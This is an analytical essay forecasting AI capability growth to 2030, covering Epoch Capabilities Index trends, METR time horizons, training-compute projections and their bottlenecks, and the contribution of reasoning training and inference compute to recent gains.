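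The idea behind this model probably holds up better than the dates it predicts. When the effects of several technologies multiply, their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. Each technology follows an S-curve, contributing its full rate while it is young and almost nothing once it matures. With three equally fast young technologies, total growth is three units a year, and it falls to two, one and then zero as they mature. A steady exponential therefore needs new technologies to arrive about as fast as old ones run out. In Ge and colleagues' account, reasoning arrived in time to take over from the scaling of base models, but no fit to past scores can show that something will take over from reasoning. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they have a point about the fragility.

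### The rate on released models

Estimates of the ECI's growth after the bend agree fairly well. Epoch AI put it at about 15 points a year after April 2024, and its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 15 points a year means one doubling every four months, close to METR's 131 days.

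Some people expected a slowdown by now. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending. That would be about 9 ECI points a year, and the record up to Astra shows nothing like it. (The author allowed for 2027, so the prediction could still come true.)

Commenters on the post noticed that METR's 80% horizon, unlike its 50% horizon, seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, jump, and then return to its old slope after o3. If so, reasoning produced a single jump, and a forecast that treats it as a continuing trend will be far too high. But METR's statistical method could produce some of that pattern. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When METR recalculated as if Claude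 Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ECI, which doesn't depend on this curve, has kept rising quickly.

In the spring of 2026, the opposite worry arose, that progress had begun to speed up again. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index. On Epoch's version, outside estimates put the model's score at about 161, which was on trend. Todd suspected that the jump was a fluke or came from an unusually large training run, and noted that one model hardly changes a fitted line.

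In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. That is 24 points higher than GPT-5 in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. Epoch has changed how it calculates the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so scores from different editions may not be comparable, and part of the excess may come from this change. METR still found an exponential trend for some capabilities in its November update, according to Newsroom America.

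The simplest description of released models is a straight line that bends in 2024 and then rises more steeply, at 14 to 16 ECI points a year. Even thezvi, who believes that progress is speeding up, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could read the public models as a single step at Mythos with the rate otherwise unchanged. METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 when its unreleased models are included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A sensible baseline is 15 points a year, but the latest record is above that line, and a few more like it would suggest a second bend.

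## Projecting training compute

The baseline of 15 ECI points a year assumes that the drivers of past progress keep growing as they did. Training compute is the easiest driver to check, because estimates go back to 2010 and data centres take so long to plan and build that some of the largest sites of 2028 already appear in public records.

### Why a steady gain takes exponential compute

In a scaling law for language models, performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The best-known version is the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

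L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (limited by the supply of text), and the other letters are fitted constants. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as the dataset grows, so enlarging only the model soon brings very little improvement. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so enlarging both tenfold takes a hundred times the compute.

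If a developer splits extra compute sensibly between model size and training data, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that the exponent was about 0.05, treating all of the loss as reducible. Since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of a smaller amount and takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. The Chinchilla fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, so a tenfold increase removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

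Diminishing returns are compatible with steady progress if compute grows exponentially. Suppose that capability S gains m points for every tenfold increase in compute C, and that compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year. Then

S = s₀ + m log₁₀ C = s₀ + m log₁₀ C₀ + (m log₁₀ g)t.

Only the last term changes with time, so capability rises by m log₁₀ g every year. If compute quadruples each year, the yearly gain is 0.6m. If it only doubles, the gain halves to 0.3m, but progress is still linear.

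Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", where resources include data and inference compute as well as training compute. He added that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for investment to stop growing. The argument depends on this second claim, because logarithmic returns alone would be a good reason to stop spending. Altman also had a commercial interest in investors believing it.

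Capability may grow faster than the logarithm of compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), considers it possible that exponential growth in compute will produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. Some of that range comes only from the choice of scale, since a time horizon that grows exponentially in hours grows linearly when counted in doublings.

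The link between loss and usefulness is weaker. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them matter little to a user. In a payroll program, one wrong variable name can make every test fail but hardly change the average. Small gains in accuracy per step can also greatly raise the success rate on a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model with a 1% error rate per step succeeds 37% of the time, and one with a 0.1% error rate succeeds 90% of the time. Loss doesn't predict when a model will become reliable at a particular task.

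Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, acknowledges that nobody can predict how much additional compute will improve a model that still scores at chance on a benchmark. Once scores have begun to rise, more compute usually raises them predictably. But compute explains only part of the difference between models. On GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, training compute accounts for 45% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.45).

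### From GPT-4 to 2030

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The projections below extend GPT-4's figure at this pace.

| Date | Growing 4 times a year | Growing 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
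| March 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| March 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| March 2030 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| December 2030 | 9 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether such growth was physically possible. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would likely be feasible by 2030. The slower column passes that level in November 2029 and the faster one in December 2028. By the end of 2030, they reach 5 and 26 times that level, respectively. Such larger runs may also be possible, but the study doesn't provide evidence that they are.

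The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is almost exactly what the slower column would imply for July 2025, when xAI released the model. Later runs may well have been larger, but developers rarely publish the figure. Compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030.

### What stands in the way

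The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the run uses, and the length of the run. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a run uses 40% of that for 100 days, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 58 million H100 equivalents. The world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

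**Chips and memory.** Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its findings to November 2026, reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. Across all manufacturers, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at about sixfold, so supply growth has already slowed sharply once. Every chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a shortage of either limits the supply of finished chips even if factories can make more processors.

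Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a run that grows fourfold a year would take 26% of it in 2030, and one that grows fivefold would take 80%. A single developer is very unlikely to get 80% of the world's AI chips for one model, so the faster column in the table is hard to believe up to 2030. Even 26% would be a lot, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute for all their work in 2025.

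Moving data between chips is another difficulty. When a developer spreads a model over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and spends more of its time waiting. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this starts to limit runs at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size that runs reach in March 2028 in the slower column. It puts a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, where delays in the steps that must happen in order would take up the whole run. Processing more examples between parameter updates reduces the number of steps and could raise both limits, if the model still learns as well.

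**Single sites.** The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. Under the same assumptions as before, that site could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October, between the two growth paths. The largest site on Epoch's list for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. A run using the whole site would finish with only about half the compute that the slower path requires by then. To stay on that path, developers would need to use larger sites than those listed or train across several, as Google has done since Gemini Ultra.

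**Electricity.** The power used by the largest training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, and on that trend Epoch AI expects a single run to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. At the start of 2026, all the world's AI chips together needed just over that. The estimate is for a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need nearer 20 gigawatts unless it lasted longer. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, one of the largest, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate a 10-gigawatt site would arrive in early 2029. Very few power stations produce that much. Developers can avoid part of the problem by splitting a run between regions and by building off-grid gas generators or solar plants with batteries. Epoch judged in 2025 that power was unlikely to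 be a bottleneck before 2028 and that any shortage after that could probably be solved. Growth since then is consistent with the first part of that judgement.

**Cost.** New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 58 million chips in the example would cost $2.9 trillion. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year on Epoch's estimate and 1.5 on Genewein and colleagues' estimate, so after four years the same computing power would cost between $570 billion and $1 trillion. A developer wouldn't charge all of this to one model, because the same chips run experiments and serve customers for years, but somebody has to pay for them in advance.

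AI companies have so far found the money for more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In June, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. To keep raising it at that pace, they would have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares. Epoch concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for 2027. After that, funding depends on investors continuing to expect revenue that doesn't exist yet, so cost is the limit most likely to tighten suddenly.

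**Length of runs.** If a run lasts too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. This limits how long runs can get, and Epoch AI cites reports that they have settled at around two months. Finishing the 2 × 10²⁹ run in 60 days would require 97 million H100 equivalents instead of 58 million.

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs. Power for the largest runs rose 2.1-fold a year, but their total energy use rose about threefold, so the runs must have become about 1.4 times longer each year. If runs stopped getting longer, annual compute growth would fall from fourfold to fivefold to roughly 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold.

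Threefold annual growth is therefore a better central projection for the largest run than fourfold or fivefold. It is close to the growth rate of the largest sites and, starting from Grok 4, gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030, the level Epoch considers feasible. Errors in this rate also have a limited effect on the forecast because returns to compute are logarithmic. Threefold growth instead of fourfold makes the largest run of 2030 about five times smaller but reduces the yearly gain from compute by only a fifth.

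### GPT-5 and the wrong kind of compute

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

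Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains OpenAI's choice with illustrative costs. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which is everything after it, including RL. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds only $4 million. With the new methods for reasoning models, scaling up post-training helped at least as much as scaling up pretraining. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, good post-training data and time, while Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding.

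Scaling up pretraining still improved models by roughly the usual amount, though less efficiently than the alternative. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, and Epoch AI found that scores on that benchmark had recently risen by 14% for each tenfold increase in compute.

This saving in compute is temporary. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, but without a published compute figure the prediction is hard to check.

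Fourfold growth a year correctly projected the size of the largest training run, Grok 4, but badly overestimated the compute used in the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the trend implied models with 32 to 56 times its compute, but most of the leading ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times as much. The ECI began to rise faster during the same period, whereas a forecast based on the size of the final training run would have predicted a near-stall in capability.

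The logarithmic argument holds only if compute includes more than final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run shrank. Developers find methods such as reasoning training through experiments, so total research compute is a more plausible cause of steady progress than final-run compute alone.

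### If compute growth slows

Total research compute is the input in the most explicit model of a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experiments raise the rate, and past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have already been found. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, which keeps this ratio constant. Algorithmic progress therefore slows whenever growth in experimental compute slows.

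Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at constant exponential rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can only happen if F is a power law, which makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of research compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, a four-month doubling time for the horizon would lengthen to eight months.

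Two trends that both rise steadily are weak evidence that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In each family, the developer used nearly the same methods to train models of several sizes. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, and a single slope for all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.91. R² rose to 0.95 after they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. They estimate that ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, but they don't consider the result decisive. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample.

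The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025. In those plans, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. This slowdown moves the forecast date for AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves in January 2028, a milestone due in January 2029 slips by one year and one due in January 2032 slips by four. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

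The model's dates now look too late. It extends a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month, about 167 hours, is less than four doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027, before the model's slowdown begins. Becker, writing as joelbkr, now leans towards this view and expects remarkable milestones before slower compute growth matters.

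Researchers also disagree about whether better algorithms could make up for missing compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will partly compensate. The model by Whitfill and colleagues allows almost no compensation, because algorithmic progress in it depends only on experiments, which need compute. When they added human researchers and let their number keep growing, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Enough researchers could change that, so AI systems that do research would matter here, but the model assumes there is no such feedback loop.

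Its central idea, that progress slows in proportion to growth in research compute, is still useful for a forecast to 2030, which then depends on when that growth slows. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use quadruples every year while the total grows 2.5-fold, they will need all of it in 2028. If their use triples each year instead, they will need a little over 60% in 2030. So fourfold growth has to end by about 2028 unless chip production grows faster, but threefold growth could conceivably continue to 2030.

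Some people expect a much sharper slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that repeating about six years of scaling would take another 20 to 25 years. By the proportional rule, that would cut the yearly gain from 15 ECI points to 4 or 5. Such a slowdown would require growth in chip supply or spending to collapse, and neither collapse is visible in the 2026 figures.

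A milder slowdown is more likely. Apart from deliberate pauses, the compute figures don't justify lowering the baseline before 2028. If growth in research compute then slows from fourfold to threefold, progress would fall from 15 points a year to about 12, or to about 10 if compute growth slows to 2.5-fold, the rate for the chip supply. Over 2029 and 2030, the total loss would be 6 to 10 points, equal to five to eight months of progress at the present rate.

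## Adding the gains from reasoning training and inference compute

After GPT-4, developers put more of their compute into reasoning training and into inference on each task. Forecasters have to estimate how much of the resulting capability gain can recur every year and how much was one-time.

### How a model learns to reason

Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning model is a simple example of RL on problems with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, each step of its RL stage used 64 problems, and the model wrote eight solutions to each. This training favours the successful solutions over the failed ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Nobody has to label the good steps. Habits such as checking a result become more common because solutions that include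 them succeed more often.

After 90 RL steps, Phi-4-reasoning had written about 46,000 solutions. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, they total 460 million tokens and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, about 20% of its pretraining compute. Microsoft had given Phi-4-reasoning a head start by first training it on solutions written by another reasoning model.

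RL gets very little information from each token. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit, so for a 10,000-token solution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield below 0.0001 bits per token. In pretraining, every token provides a correction. But some bits are more useful than others. Learning that a proof works may be more useful than learning which of two synonyms a writer chose, and RL can find methods that appear in no human text.

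### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it can notice a mistake and start again. Another is to run the model many times and keep one answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts include a correct one 63% of the time, and 1,000 almost always do. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a problem often misreads it the same way again.

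Developers also need a way to pick out the correct attempt. A program can do this if the task comes with tests, but otherwise they rely on a majority vote or another model's ratings. METR's (2026) review of capability metrics cites research in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. When voting or ratings were used to choose the answer, results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

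Parallel agents can divide the work instead of repeating it. One copy of a model might look for a bug in a payroll program while another writes tests. Dividing the work shortens the wait, but every copy uses its own tokens. It also helps little when each step depends on the one before.

### What the extra compute buys

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against inference compute on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, reads the chart as a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute. That is about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase, the same logarithmic pattern as with training compute. The line can't continue to 100%, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling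 & the Log-x Chart* shows that such lines are usually the middle of an S-curve.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published curves with numbers on both axes in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains above the usual budget (the upper end where there is a range). The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

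| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
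| HealthBench (medical advice, own point scale) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the raised one. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stay flat as the budget rises. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

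The curves also somewhat overstate how useful the models are in practice, because they count a task as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one. A user normally needs one answer, and when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The gains also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't.

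Newer models generally gain more from a large token budget. They solve harder tasks, and more consistently, which McFadyen and colleagues found explains more of the improvement between generations than using fewer tokens does. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the measured doubling time depends on the budget the evaluator chooses.

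### Why RL could grow so fast, but only once

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Nobody could expand total training compute at that pace, but reasoning compute could grow that fast because it started from almost nothing.

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
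| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the bill, and the third multiplies it by 5.5.

At tenfold growth every four months (a thousandfold a year), RL would go from 1% of pretraining to parity in eight months if pretraining stood still. If RL instead starts at 1% of a total that grows 4.5-fold a year, its share after t years is

0.01 × (1,000 / 4.5)^t.

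RL's share of the run reaches one half in just under nine months. At the same growth rate, it would exceed 100% soon after ten months, so the growth has to slow before then. After it slows, RL can grow only about as fast as the total.

If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, RL's yearly contribution depends on how many tenfold increases fit into a year. There are three before parity and only 0.65 (log₁₀ 4.5) afterwards, so the contribution would fall by nearly four-fifths, even though developers would be spending more on RL than ever.

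The compute used for RL has probably matched that used for pretraining by now, but the evidence is indirect. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought RL might catch up with total training compute within a year. That July, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL compute already matched pretraining compute. In October, Ord guessed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity. There seem to be no public figures comparing the two for any leading model of 2026.

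The ECI does not show the expected slowdown, since the record scores of autumn 2026 were on or above its trend. Better RL methods may have made each unit of compute more effective, or developers may have returned to larger pretraining runs. Released models may also still be benefiting from the last cheap increases in RL training, in which case the slowdown is only delayed.

A temporary speed-up leaves a permanent gain. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are about ten times longer after two years of doubling every 3.5 months than if they had doubled every 7 months. If the pace now fell back to 7 months, the tenfold gain would remain, but forecasters shouldn't expect another.

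### Ord's case that users pay for the gains

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* stresses that o1 beat GPT-4o through a new method, without much more training compute. Ord replies in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the cost of the improvement had moved from training to inference, which users pay for.

He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and used it to estimate the model's score at the base model's token count. The gap between that estimate and the base model's score is the gain from RL at equal length. He attributed the rest of the reasoning model's improvement to longer reasoning.

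| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. A developer pays that extra training cost once and can spread it over all its customers, but it pays for the longer reasoning with every answer.

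The calculation covers one pair of models, and a straight line is doubtful near 0% or 100%. The split is useful for describing who pays for the improvement, but it is little evidence of what caused it, since the base model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without RL.

Ord also argues that RL itself adds little capability. A companion chart from OpenAI shows o1's AIME score rising from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grows a hundredfold. This slope is about half that of the inference chart, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times the inference compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the step from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. From these figures, Ord concludes that RL compute would need to grow a millionfold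 to deliver one such step. That was feasible when RL used very little compute, but once RL compute matches pre-training compute, it would mean a million times the total training compute.

The millionfold figure is uncertain because it comes from multiplying rough exchange rates from different sources. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord had to read the slopes off a few points on an unlabelled axis. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. If the slope were doubled in Ord's calculation, RL would need only a thousandfold increase. That would still be expensive after parity, so the objection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

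### What a task costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined whether agents were becoming too expensive to use. He took a METR chart of time horizon against spending and divided each cost by the length of the task in human hours. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 where its performance began to level off. The o3 model cost $40 an hour at its cheapest point and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

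GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so each attempt at a two-hour task cost $240. Cost per success, a common measure, is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At a 50% chance, that is $480, twice what the engineer would charge for the same job. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that GPT-5 always fails. Ord warns, however, that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that its estimates may be several times too high.

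Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Developers can cut costs by training small models on the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and running them on better chips. Epoch says these small models tend to be more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the saving on real work may be smaller.

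Ord's complaint and the reply can both be right, because the reply concerns older capabilities and Ord's complaint concerns today's best. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result had fallen remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more costly models. High costs therefore delay the use of a new capability but don't prevent it. If an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first manages a task, and its cost falls five- to tenfold a year, it will match the person's cost in 12 to 17 months.

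### Longer tasks or more lavish spending

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates spending more because agents do larger tasks from spending more on the same task. If a person charges $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $10, the agent costs 10% as much as the person. If the next agent does an eight-hour task for $80, spending has risen eightfold but is still 10% of the human cost. This can continue for as long as models improve. If developers instead spend $80 on the same one-hour task to make success more likely, the cost rises to 80% of the human's, and another eightfold increase would make the agent more expensive than the person. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second case, and he suspected that it explained only a minority of the progress in 2025. His charts illustrate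 the distinction with invented data, so they don't show how much each case contributed.

AISI found that, across its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0, where 1.0 means exact proportion. This favours Greenblatt's view, since much of the extra spending went on longer work. But in AISI's rounded examples, token use rises from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work, much faster than this exponent implies. If the examples are more accurate, long tasks become steadily more expensive relative to human labour.

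Progress was fast even under a fixed token limit, which is a stronger reason to doubt that increased inference compute explains most of the trend. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and found that their time horizons in cybersecurity had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models may have used more of the tokens they were allowed, but a higher limit can't be the cause.

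*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) adds that, for most tasks, agents either cost less than people or can't do the task at all. Cunningham, who works at METR, takes this to mean that returns diminish faster for agents than for people. However, the range of budgets that agents can use productively may be growing. In March 2026, AISI reported that models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets in cybersecurity.

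Ord's account fits the arrival of reasoning models well, which used up to 30 times as much compute on the same question. It fits later progress less well, because much of that came from models that could do longer tasks and do more within the same compute limit.

### Entering the driver after 2026

The baseline of 15 ECI points a year already includes the past gains from RL and inference compute, so a forecaster shouldn't add anything for them. After parity, RL compute grows with total training compute. The adjustment for compute, which lowers the rate to about 10 to 12 points a year after 2028, therefore already includes any later slowdown in RL's growth, and a forecaster shouldn't subtract it again.

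A lower path should allow for the possibility that the RL gains that take little compute end late. If progress returned to seven-month doublings at the start of 2027, the ECI would rise about 9 points a year and be 24 points below an unbroken baseline at the end of 2030. The 2026 results make this less likely than continued growth near 15 points a year, but they cover too little time after parity to rule it out.

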